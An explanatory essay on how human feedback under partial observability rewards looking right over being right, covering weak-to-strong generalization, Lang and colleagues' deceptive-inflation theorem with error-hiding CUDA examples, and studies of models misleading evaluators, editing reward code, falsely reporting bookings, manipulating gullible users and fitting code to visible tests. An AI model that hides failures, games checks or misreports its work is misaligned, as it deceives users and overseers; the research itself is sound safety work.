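A strong model trained to match a weaker model's wrong labels can do better than the labels. The usual explanation is that the strong model has already learned the relevant concepts, and the weak labels only indicate which one to use. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of snapshots from the pretraining of language models. Early snapshots could not surpass a weak supervisor, and the ability appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining continued. Their theory also predicts that the strong model improves at first and then levels off because of the supervisor's systematic errors. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives the improvement over the supervisor mathematically, but assumes that the strong model has prior knowledge of the task.

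More training on weak labels can undo the benefit. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that fits the labels perfectly would copy its supervisor exactly and have a PGR of zero. They saw signs of this in reward modelling, where large students sometimes improved and then got worse during their first pass through the data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that an intermediate number of weak labels works best, and cites the same pattern in larger experiments with language models. Developers would need to know when to stop training, and the obvious way to find out is to test the student against correct labels.

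How much a student improves on its labels depends on the kind of errors in them as well as the number. Burns and colleagues made sets of labels with equal accuracy but different kinds of errors. When the errors were random, the student could learn the underlying pattern and do much better than its labels, but it hardly improved on a supervisor whose judgments were simple enough to reproduce exactly. In another test, they added the weak model's answer to each prompt and asked the student what it thought, so the student could match its labels by repeating that answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and PGR with the confidence method fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

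The student in this experiment is much like the human simulator. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. That is encouraging, but language models are pretrained to predict what people write, and these students had not been pretrained to predict their weak supervisors.

Developers could instead try to remove the bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict from the weak model's internal state whether its label is correct, then trains the strong model only on labels predicted to be correct. The strong model can then label data for the next model. But the network has to learn to recognise wrong labels from cases where someone knows the answer, and if all human experts make the same mistake, nobody can supply those cases.

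### A hard question and a hidden outcome

All these experiments use hard questions whose answers somebody knows. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions nobody can reliably answer, such as unsolved scientific problems. Hidden outcomes raise a further difficulty, because they may contain something absent from all the training cases.

Lang and Forré give a condition that makes the difference precise. They assume that a person values a course of events by adding up its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes it:

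G = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …,

where λ is the amount of each feature and R its value. Suppose the person judges some cases correctly and the features are known. Their feedback then settles the value of any other case whose features are a linear combination of the features in the cases they judged.

The coding assistant's work can be described by two features, the number of bugs fixed and the number of tests secretly suppressed. People have judged cases with one bug fixed and no suppression, written (1, 0). A much bigger job might be (50, 0), which is 50 times (1, 0), so those judgments determine its value. Secretly suppressing one test is (0, 1), which is not a multiple of (1, 0), so any value for it fits the feedback. Correct labels on larger jobs without suppression wouldn't change this.

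A level 5 maths problem is mostly like the (50, 0) case. It takes more steps than a level 1 problem, but a correct answer means the same thing. Success on harder problems is some evidence against the worst kind of imitation, because a model that had learned to answer like a 3rd-grader should fail college science. It is weaker evidence against a model that answers like a well-informed adult, because that model and a truthful one score the same on questions with known answers. They differ only where the best-informed people are wrong, and benchmarks exclude those cases because their answer keys rely on what people already know.

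Pretraining makes the results harder still to interpret. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions before, and recommended tests that are private or newer than the models. Even if the models had not seen those exact questions, the internet contains many expert answers to college science questions. A model trained on easy questions may only need to learn to sound like an expert.

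The photograph experiment is the best reply to this objection. The strong networks had learned from images alone, without labels, yet they recovered about half of the gap. So a model can surpass its supervisor without having read the answers. But everything the networks needed to know was visible in the photographs, and AlexNet's mistakes came from its being a weak network, not from hidden tampering.

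A model may be more likely to learn mistakes from human labels than from a weak model's labels, because people who see the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Clymer and colleagues found that reward models preferred human misconceptions even though their training data was not designed to teach any. Burns and colleagues suggest replacing the weak model with people who know less, such as 3rd-graders, to see whether the results hold. That would test human errors directly, though adults can still recognise a child's mistakes.

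Defenders of these experiments can reply that no test will match the real problem exactly, because nobody can score a case that nobody can judge. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose using many different imperfect tests, much as engineers test aircraft parts in wind tunnels. They found that the pattern of successes and failures in a 13-billion-parameter model predicted the pattern in a 30-billion-parameter one, with a correlation of 0.95. Developers might therefore discover some failures by testing smaller models before they train larger ones.

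The most informative tests would use hard cases that contain something the easy ones lack. The measurement tampering datasets have this structure. On their stories about an AI earning money, probes trained only on the trusted cases did worse than guessing.

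## What does human feedback reward when the evaluator sees only part of the outcome?

Developers often collect feedback on work that nobody has fully seen. ChatGPT's users, for example, can rate an answer without seeing the web pages that the model read while writing it, and Lang and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to train on such ratings. Some of the labels collected this way are misleading. Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically what a policy learns from them, assuming unlimited feedback from an evaluator who has the right values but may be wrong about what happened.

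### How good the evaluator thinks it was

Let s stand for a complete course of events, such as every command that an AI assistant ran on a user's computer and what each one did. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and several courses of events may leave the same log. For each s′ that could explain a log o, the evaluator has a degree of belief B(s′ | o), and these add up to 1. The apparent return is the average return according to that belief:

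G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), added up over every possible s′.

Suppose a log could come from a success worth 10 or a failure worth −5, and the evaluator is 80% sure it was a success. The apparent return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, whichever happened.

The evaluator prefers A to B with probability σ(β · [G_obs(A) − G_obs(B)]). Standard RLHF uses the same formula but with the true return G in place of G_obs. With enough comparisons, the reward model therefore learns the differences in apparent return, and the algorithm uses them as if they were differences in true return. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π with the highest

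J_obs(π) = the average of G_obs over the courses of events that π produces,

although people wanted the highest J(π), the same average with G. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it fits the same judgments.

This derivation works only if the same events always leave the same log. It also assumes that evaluators calculate exact averages, which people don't do. Lang and colleagues consider that assumption generous and expect real feedback to cause problems at least as bad.

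Apparent return can also leave something out entirely. If the logs never change the evaluator's beliefs about damage to other files, that damage does not affect G_obs. Lang and colleagues relate this to *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), which analyses what happens when an AI's reward omits things people value.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can be wrong in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define two errors:

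overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)),

underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

In the example above, the evaluator overestimates the failure by 12 and underestimates the success by 3. Averaging these errors over everything a policy does gives its average overestimation error, Ē⁺(π), and its average underestimation error, Ē⁻(π).

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy, here the truly best one, if its Ē⁺ and apparent return are both higher. It shows overjustification if its Ē⁻ and true return are both lower. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate why informing people can be bad with a PhD student who meets their adviser for an hour a week. The student could summarise the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next. If they spend the whole hour on the summary,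 the adviser learns more about the past week but the research suffers.

The main theorem compares π*, a policy that maximises true return, with π_obs, a policy that maximises apparent return, when neither maximises both. If the same events always produce the same observations, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof takes only a few lines. For any course of events, at least one of the two errors is zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. The averages obey the same rule, Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π). Writing this out for both policies, subtracting and rearranging gives

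[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)].

Both brackets on the right are positive, because π_obs has the higher apparent return and π* has the higher true return. At least one bracket on the left must therefore be positive too. If the first is positive, π_obs has both the higher overestimation error and the higher apparent return, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, π_obs has both the lower underestimation error and the lower true return, which is overjustification.

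*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A policy's evaluation error is J_obs − J. A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference between their true returns.

The theorem follows from the definitions of its terms, so it applies to any task that meets its conditions. It doesn't determine how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one, or how much true return is lost when it does, because both depend on the task and on what the evaluator believes.

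### Hiding a failed installation

In the first worked example, an assistant has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, software for running general computations on graphics cards. The reward is 1 for installing the drivers, 10 for a successful CUDA installation and −5 for a failed one. The assistant can add a suffix to the CUDA command that discards error messages. The evaluator dislikes hidden errors, so hiding a failure lowers the reward by a further r. A successful installation produces a success message with or without the suffix.

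Suppose the log shows that the drivers installed and contains nothing about CUDA. Either the assistant stopped there, for a return of 1, or a CUDA installation failed and the suffix hid the error, for a return of −4 − r. Let h be the evaluator's degree of belief in the hidden failure. The apparent return of this log is then 1 − h(5 + r). If p is the chance that the CUDA installation succeeds, the assistant's options after installing the drivers are as follows:

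| Option | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| Install CUDA openly | 11 − 15(1 − p) | 11 − 15(1 − p) |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | 11 − (15 + r)(1 − p) | 11 − (1 − p)[10 + h(5 + r)] |

The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. An open failure looks as bad as it is, −4, while a hidden one looks like 1 − h(5 + r). Hiding therefore has the higher apparent return whenever

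h < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. An evaluator who thinks 67% of silent logs hide a failure (h = 67%) is below this threshold and still rewards the assistant for hiding errors. The threshold falls as the evaluator's dislike of hidden errors grows, and with r = 5 it is 50%.

When p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 0.5, installing openly has a true return of 3.5, the best available, and hiding errors has a true return of 3. But hiding errors has an apparent return of 4.5, so RLHF selects it. The evaluator overestimates the return by 1.5 on average, which is deceptive inflation.

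If h rises to 0.9, hiding looks like 3.3 and the open installation wins. It might seem that developers just need suspicious evaluators. But suspicion also falls on an assistant that did nothing wrong. When the installation succeeds less than a third of the time, it isn't worth attempting, and the best policy is to stop after the drivers. With p = 0.1 and h = 0.9, the figures are:

| Option | True return | Apparent return |
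|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA openly | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In this case, RLHF trains the assistant to attempt the installation in view of the evaluator, even though it fails nine times out of ten. The evaluator distrusts the silence that follows stopping and rates a visible failure higher. This is an example of overjustification, because the assistant gives up 3.5 of true return to keep the evaluator from underestimating it, as would have happened by 5.4 if it had stopped.

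Hiding the errors leaves the same log as stopping if the installation fails, and a better log if it succeeds. So for any value of h, the apparent return of hiding is higher than that of stopping, by p[10 + h(5 + r)]. As long as the installation has some chance of success, RLHF will never choose to stop, however much or little the evaluator suspects.

Lang and colleagues checked the first case by training reward models on choices from a simulated evaluator, with p = 0.5 and various values of h and r. The trained policy switched from hiding errors to installing openly exactly where the formula predicts.

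### Needless proof of honest work

The second example reverses the logging. The assistant installs Python and then, optionally, the numerical library NumPy. By default, the NumPy command logs only errors, so a quiet success leaves the same log as stopping after Python. The assistant can instead ask for verbose output, which proves that the installation worked but adds text the evaluator would prefer not to see. The reward is 5 for a quiet success, 5 − r for a verbose one, and −1 for a failure.

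Let t be the evaluator's degree of belief, on seeing nothing about NumPy, that it installed quietly. Leaving out the return from Python, which is the same for every option, the figures for p = 0.5 and r = 1 are:

| Option after installing Python | True return | Apparent return if t = 0.9 | Apparent return if t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
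| Install NumPy with verbose output | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the evaluator is trusting, the assistant does nothing and still receives credit for the installation, whereas a suspicious evaluator gets pages of unwanted output. With these rewards, the outcome changes at t = 0.3, and in general it changes at t = [p(6 − r) − 1] / 5.

The quiet installation is the best policy, but it never has the highest apparent return. When it succeeds, it looks the same as stopping, and when it fails, it leaves an error in the log that stopping would have avoided. In the experiments, the trained policies matched these predictions except in four settings, where the theory predicted stopping but the policies chose verbose output.

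Stopping also shows that the definition of overjustification is broader than its name. With t = 0.9, the evaluator overestimates stopping by 4.5, which is deceptive inflation. But the evaluator underestimates the quiet installation by 0.25 on average and never underestimates stopping, so stopping also counts as overjustification, even though an assistant that skips half its task isn't trying too hard to prove itself. The theorem depends on this broad definition because its two categories have to cover every way the best-looking policy can fall short.

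RLHF can also train a policy to conceal bad luck. In another example, some episodes begin in a bad state that the evaluator can't tell apart from a good one. The policy could move on to the good state and collect its reward, but the extra step would show the evaluator that the episode began in the bad state. If the bad state is bad enough, RLHF favours a policy that skips the reward.

### Would a better evaluator help?

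An evaluator who knew exactly which policy produced a log and how the computer works, and who reasoned perfectly from the evidence, would not be misled on average. If they knew that the assistant always tries CUDA with errors hidden, they would conclude from a log showing only the drivers that the attempt had failed, so h = 1. If they knew that it always stops, h would be 0. With these values, the formulas give each policy its true return, which is 3 for hiding errors (with p = 0.5 and r = 1) and 1 for stopping.

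Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs = J for any such evaluator. The evaluator may still misjudge a particular log, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel out over everything the policy does. Lang and colleagues call the case unrealistic, since someone who knew this much could work out a policy's return without looking at any logs. Real evaluators compare logs without knowing which policy produced them, so they have to use one value of h for all silent logs. No single value is right both for an assistant that always stops and for one that always hides its errors.

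Evaluators can't always avoid the problem by answering more cleverly. Lang and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes: poor, fair and excellent. The evaluator can recognise the poor outcome but can't tell the other two apart, so the feedback can't favour the excellent outcome over the fair one. If the feedback favours their shared appearance, the policy aims for the fair outcome, because aiming for the excellent one occasionally produces the poor one. If the feedback favours the poor outcome, the policy aims for that instead.

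Comparing a policy's actual return with the evaluator's estimate won't necessarily reveal how much return was lost. Suppose that options worth 10 and −100 look alike, as do options worth 5 and 4, and that the evaluator thinks the two options in each pair are equally likely. The first pair then has an apparent return of −45 and the second 4.5. If the option worth 4 sometimes goes wrong and leads to the outcome worth −100, RLHF will favour the option worth 5. This policy does slightly better than the evaluator thinks, but it earns only half of what was available, because the option worth 10 looks the same as the one worth −100. Conversely, a policy can be the best one available even though the evaluator overestimates its return.

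### If developers know what the evaluator believes

Developers could show evaluators more, or wait until the results are known before asking for feedback. Lang and colleagues consider the case where developers can do neither but know what the evaluator believes. The simulated robot hand, for example, won approval by hovering in front of a ball. If developers know that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the approval as evidence that holding the ball is good. The learning algorithm then searches for a return function that explains the evaluator's choices when averaged over what the evaluator believed might have happened.

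This works only if the feedback determines a single return function. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same message with or without the suffix that hides errors, and both versions have a return of 11. If the evaluator thinks them equally likely, the feedback shows only that their average return is 11. Returns of 1 for success without the suffix and 21 for success with it would give the same average, as would −89 and 111. An algorithm that picks either of these pairs will train the assistant to use the suffix, even though it has a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

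Lang and colleagues generalise this by writing the returns as a column of numbers G, with one entry for each possible course of events. The belief matrix **B** has a row for each observation and a column for each course of events, so **B**G lists the apparent return of every observation. Adding G′ to G leaves all the feedback unchanged if **B**G′ = 0. These changes form the kernel of **B**, written ker **B**. In the CUDA example, the row for the success message contains ½ and ½, so adding −10 to one return and +10 to the other leaves the feedback unchanged.

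Some changes in the kernel are impossible, however, because a return has to be a sum of rewards for the states along the way. Let **Γ** be the matrix that turns rewards for states into returns. The returns it can produce are its image, im **Γ**. The feedback therefore determines the return function up to an added constant and any element of

ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**,

which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback is enough to identify the best policy.

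In the NumPy example, the feedback leaves no ambiguity about values, although two courses of events produce the same log there too. The evaluator can clearly see the value of doing nothing, of failing straight away, and of installing Python and then failing. The difference between the first two is the penalty for a failure. Adding that penalty back to the third gives the value of installing Python and stopping. This is one of the two explanations for the shared log, so the algorithm can work out the value of the other, a quiet success. If the evaluator gives a quiet success a 10% probability and values the log at 0.5 more than Python alone, a quiet success must be worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 more than Python alone.

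No such route exists in the CUDA example. An installation that succeeds with the suffix ends in a distinct state, and the evaluator's only evidence of that state is a log that could also mean something else.

### Four small tests

Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with belief-aware learning on both examples, using a simulated evaluator. The belief-aware algorithm knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. The training data gave the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 possible pairs of distinct courses of events, and r was 1 throughout. All ten runs in each setting led to the same policy.

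| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief about the ambiguous log | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware learning | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install openly |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Install openly | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% sure of a quiet success | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
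| NumPy | 50% | 10% sure of a quiet success | Verbose output | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four cases, and belief-aware learning found it in three. The ambiguity described above caused belief-aware learning to fail in the first case, where the reward model fitted the feedback but still made hiding errors the best choice. The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the method's success there to luck. Only the two NumPy cases, where the theory had already shown that the feedback contained enough information, are evidence that the method works for the intended reason.

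When ambiguity remains, belief-aware learning can do worse than standard RLHF. Suppose two options are worth 1 each and look the same, and a third is worth 2 and looks different. Standard RLHF correctly picks the third, because the first two are worth what they appear to be. But if the evaluator thinks those two equally likely, returns of 101, −99 and 2 fit the feedback just as well, because the first two average 1. Those returns would make one of the worst options look best. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for algorithms that act cautiously when several return functions fit the feedback. The watering robot's ensemble of reward models was an attempt at this for missing labels.

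### How accurate must the beliefs be?

Developers will never know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief matrix leads to only a small error in the inferred returns. If ρ is the limit on the error in the matrix, then

size of the error in G ≤ ρ · (size of G) · C,

where C depends on the true belief matrix and is large when very different return functions would produce nearly the same feedback.

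The last NumPy case shows that C matters in practice. The evaluator is 10% sure of a quiet success. If developers assume 20%, the algorithm infers that a quiet success is worth 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. A verbose success, which the evaluator sees clearly, is worth 4, so the policy goes back to producing unwanted output. It installs quietly only if the assumed figure is below 12.5%. Because the evaluator gives so little weight to a quiet success, overestimating the figure by three percentage points is enough to undo the correction.

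*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the learning algorithm, not the evaluator, has to infer hidden states. Part of the paper's bound on the error in the learned reward shrinks as people make more comparisons. Another part depends on how accurately the algorithm models its environment, and more comparisons don't reduce it. Errors in the inferred states can also build up over time. To limit this, the proof assumes that the effect of past states fades fairly quickly. Many software tasks don't fit that assumption, because an error that goes unnoticed in the first hour can still matter in the tenth.

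People's beliefs are also less stable than a fixed matrix suggests. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports a human study in which evaluators' preferences depended on how capable they thought the agent was, and simple interventions changed those preferences. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. An evaluator who assumes perfect driving may prefer the cliff road, and a policy trained on that preference may drive over the edge if it drives imperfectly. The assumption of perfect driving is a belief about what the agent will do later, so a matrix of beliefs about past events leaves it out.

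### Beliefs about features

Even for a single computer, nobody could write down every course of events and how strongly an evaluator believes in each. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as the number of bugs fixed. The evaluator multiplies each feature's value, R, by the amount they believe is present, ε, instead of the real amount:

G_obs = ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂ + ….

If the coding assistant secretly suppresses a failing test, the outcome is (0, 1), meaning no bugs fixed and one test suppressed. The evaluator reads a clean report, believes the outcome was (1, 0) and gives a score of +1. Standard RLHF assigns that +1 to the suppression. A belief-aware algorithm instead infers that fixing a bug is worth +1. This is correct, but no bug was fixed, and the suppression that did happen now has no label.

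Another observation can reveal the missing value if it makes the evaluator suspect suppression, even wrongly. Suppose a report looks slightly odd, the evaluator's belief is (0.6, 0.4), and they give a score of 0.2. Since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × R₂ = 0.2, the value of a suppressed test must be −1. Lang and Forré also allow developers to show people simulated situations to learn their opinions, so a staged case of suppression would also reveal this value.

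They call a belief model complete if no ambiguity remains. This is guaranteed when every feature vector that can occur is a linear combination of feature vectors the evaluator would infer from some observation. False beliefs are as useful as true ones for this purpose, as long as developers know what they are, whereas their condition for training on easy cases requires the evaluator to judge those cases correctly.

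Developers don't know which features a person uses. Lang and Forré argue that developers may not need to know, because they can use a different model that covers the person's belief model. A covering model can represent every return function that the person's true belief model allows, together with the feedback that would result. If it is also complete, developers can use it in place of the true model and still infer the right returns.

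One way to establish coverage is to find a linear translation from the model's features to the evaluator's. Suppose the evaluator cares about the total number of bugs fixed, while the model counts small and large bugs separately. Adding the two counts gives the evaluator's feature. The translation must also work for beliefs. If a clean report convinces the evaluator that the assistant fixed one bug, the model's estimates of how many small and large bugs the evaluator believes were fixed must add up to one. In another of the paper's examples, developers know only that the evaluator's features don't change under a certain symmetry, as when the evaluator doesn't care whether a room is the original or its mirror image. A model that allows every reward function with that symmetry covers the evaluator's and, in this example, is also complete.

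There is a tradeoff between coverage and completeness. Adding features to a model makes it more likely to include whatever the person cares about, but it also adds values to infer, which requires feedback on a wider range of believed situations. At the extreme, a model with a separate feature for every course of events covers any evaluator, but brings back the ambiguity of the CUDA example.

### Could a large model supply the features?

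Lang and Forré propose building covering models from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. They are encouraged by research on sparse autoencoders, small networks that linearly translate a language model's internal state into features people can interpret. If a foundation model's features are rich enough, a person's own features may be linear combinations of them, and nobody would have to list the person's features by hand. The proposal is preliminary, and they did not test it.

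For the robot hand, such a model would need one set of features for what happened in the simulation, which should represent a hovering hand, and another for what a person would believe after watching the video, which should represent a grasp. Developers would use the second set to learn from people's feedback how much each feature is worth, then apply those values to the first set when they train the policy. Hovering would then no longer receive the reward that people meant for grasping.

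The human simulator from the SmartVault problem is useful here, since the method has to predict what a mistaken person would believe. But the method also needs features that track what really happened, including anything people would miss. If the foundation model's features for the full simulation reflect only what a well-informed person would conclude, the policy can still gain from whatever that person would miss. So the proposal still requires extracting a model's latent knowledge, although it may make this easier. Developers would only need the model to have features from which the right values can be computed, not to answer questions in words.

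In November 2026, Li and colleagues objected that belief models depend on belief states specified by hand, which don't carry over to open-ended work by AI agents. This is a fair criticism of the belief matrix, which Lang and colleagues could write out only because each of their examples has few possible histories. Foundation models are meant to replace hand specification, but they would have to predict people's mistakes accurately. In the NumPy example, a few percentage points separated the right policy from the wrong one. Li and colleagues instead trained a monitor that inspects the agent's full record, which avoids modelling the evaluator's beliefs but requires access to what the evaluator didn't see.

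## Do language models trained on approval get better at looking right than at being right?

The theory predicts that training on apparent return will favour failures that look like successes, but it represents the evaluator as a formula. The best-known evidence about real evaluators comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which 45 people judged the work of small language models before and after RLHF. After training, people approved more of the work, but hardly any more of it was correct. Other researchers have since found serious faults in the study's training methods.

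### Wrong answers that people approved

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. R* measures what developers want, which here is a correct answer. R_human measures whether a person working under a time limit accepts the answer. R_train is the automatic score that training maximises, and it imitates people's judgments. The researchers expected the policy to exploit weaknesses in R_train. If people shared those weaknesses, R_human would rise too, while R* would not.

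They used two tasks. In the reading task, from the QuALITY benchmark, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had determined each correct answer. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, a program is correct if it passes every test for its problem (34 on average).

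For the reading task, the researchers trained policies on two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and a more general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two AI models. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers approximated those judgments with a score, R_train. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so R_train was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. R_train correlated with people's judgments at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another, whereas true correctness correlated with them at only 0.49.

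Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option of running their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model had produced an output. In the table of results, the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, calculated on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

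| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of answers, which is worse than random guessing. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result.

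The models invented evidence both before and after training, but people found it more convincing after training. The trained models' arguments also contained fewer contradictions. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so people relied more on running tests, and some of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote. For one problem, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the evaluator tried.

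When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose and the false-positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, made wrong answers persuasive.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe. Earlier researchers had built one from a model's internal states as it gave true and false answers to simple questions, such as whether it was a helpful AI. That probe scored 0.993 out of 1 at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them when it saw a trigger. On the RLHF model, an improved version did little better than chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that success at detecting planted deception does not reliably predict success at detecting deception that arises by accident. But a small model that writes a faulty program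 may not represent the fault internally, in which case no probe could find it.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work. When they repeated the training for the reading task, the policies learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. The starting model that the original team had released already answered B to 88.5% of questions. This led them to examine the code, where they found two major faults:

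- The policy saw only the beginning of each story, because the code cut the text off after a few hundred tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question.
- The reward model saw none of the story. It received the question, the two options and the policy's argument.

The policy therefore couldn't work out most answers, and the reward model couldn't check them but could still reward arguments that sounded plausible. The programming task had a milder version of this problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read.

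Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they object that the paper never mentions these limits, because a table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the passage isn't among them. The original team replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation, and that the judges in an earlier study didn't see all of the story either. But those judges had other help in checking the arguments, and the evaluators in this study could read the passage.

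Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and prompted the policy to reason before answering. With these corrections, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The training reward rose in both setups.

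In another run, they again gave the policy shortened stories and hid the stories from the reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text largely explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell during training, even though both faults were back. This conflicts with their statement that the reward hacking they observed was "entirely due to" those faults, because the change of model or prompt must have mattered too.

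Their definition of reward hacking is also stricter than the original hypothesis. It requires training reward to rise and accuracy to fall, whereas Wen and colleagues predicted only that reward would rise much more than correctness. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near 50% still fits that prediction.

Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain a policy with the task-specific reward model or on the programming task, partly because each run with full stories took about three days on eight high-end processors. They also didn't repeat the human study. The corrected policy still gave wrong answers 28% of the time, and nobody measured whether people found these more convincing than its wrong answers from before training.

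They say that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people in theory, and that this has happened in deployed systems that learned from users' ratings. They question whether, and how strongly, it happens in standard RLHF, where developers collect judgments from annotators.

The human results still hold after the criticism, but they support a narrower claim. People who could consult the passage accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and faults in the training code don't change that. But the reading experiment shows what can happen when the overseer has no access to the evidence and the AI has little, not that ordinary RLHF produces such models. That situation can arise, for example when users rate an answer without seeing the web pages behind it, but most developers would try to fix a policy that answers B to nearly everything.

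The programming result is stronger, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward had a realistic gap, covering only two easy tests out of about 34. The policy never trained on the evaluators' own tests, yet its wrong programs became better at passing them.

### Rewards that leave room for pretence

Other experiments separate visible success from true success and record both. In 2024, Denison and others trained a model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. One task rewarded the model when every item on a checklist was ticked, and the model could edit the checklist without doing the work. After training on the whole series, the model edited the code that calculated its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials. Wen and colleagues point out that the researchers had designed these rewards to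 be easy to exploit. The experiment shows that learning to cheat on a visible score can occasionally lead to more serious cheating, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would lead a model to start cheating.

Also in 2024, Williams and others trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, an error the user couldn't see prevented the assistant from making a booking, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. An annotator with access to the booking system could have caught the lie, but a user rates the conversation before finding out that there is no reservation. In other tests, only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, and the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Since the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, the experiment can't show how often real users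 would reward such behaviour.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

Coding agents offer a more realistic comparison. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, studied agents that fix bugs from real software projects on GitHub. An agent earned its reward if its fix passed the project's tests. The team also had an automated reviewer examine the commands, file changes and network requests in each attempt.

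The reviewer found that in 30% of attempts, agents fitted their code to the tests they could see. Those attempts passed the final tests 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Agents searched for existing solutions in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those passed. Agents may fit their code to the visible tests mainly when a bug is hard, so these figures don't show that doing so lowers their chance of success. Comparing attempts at the same bug would be fairer.

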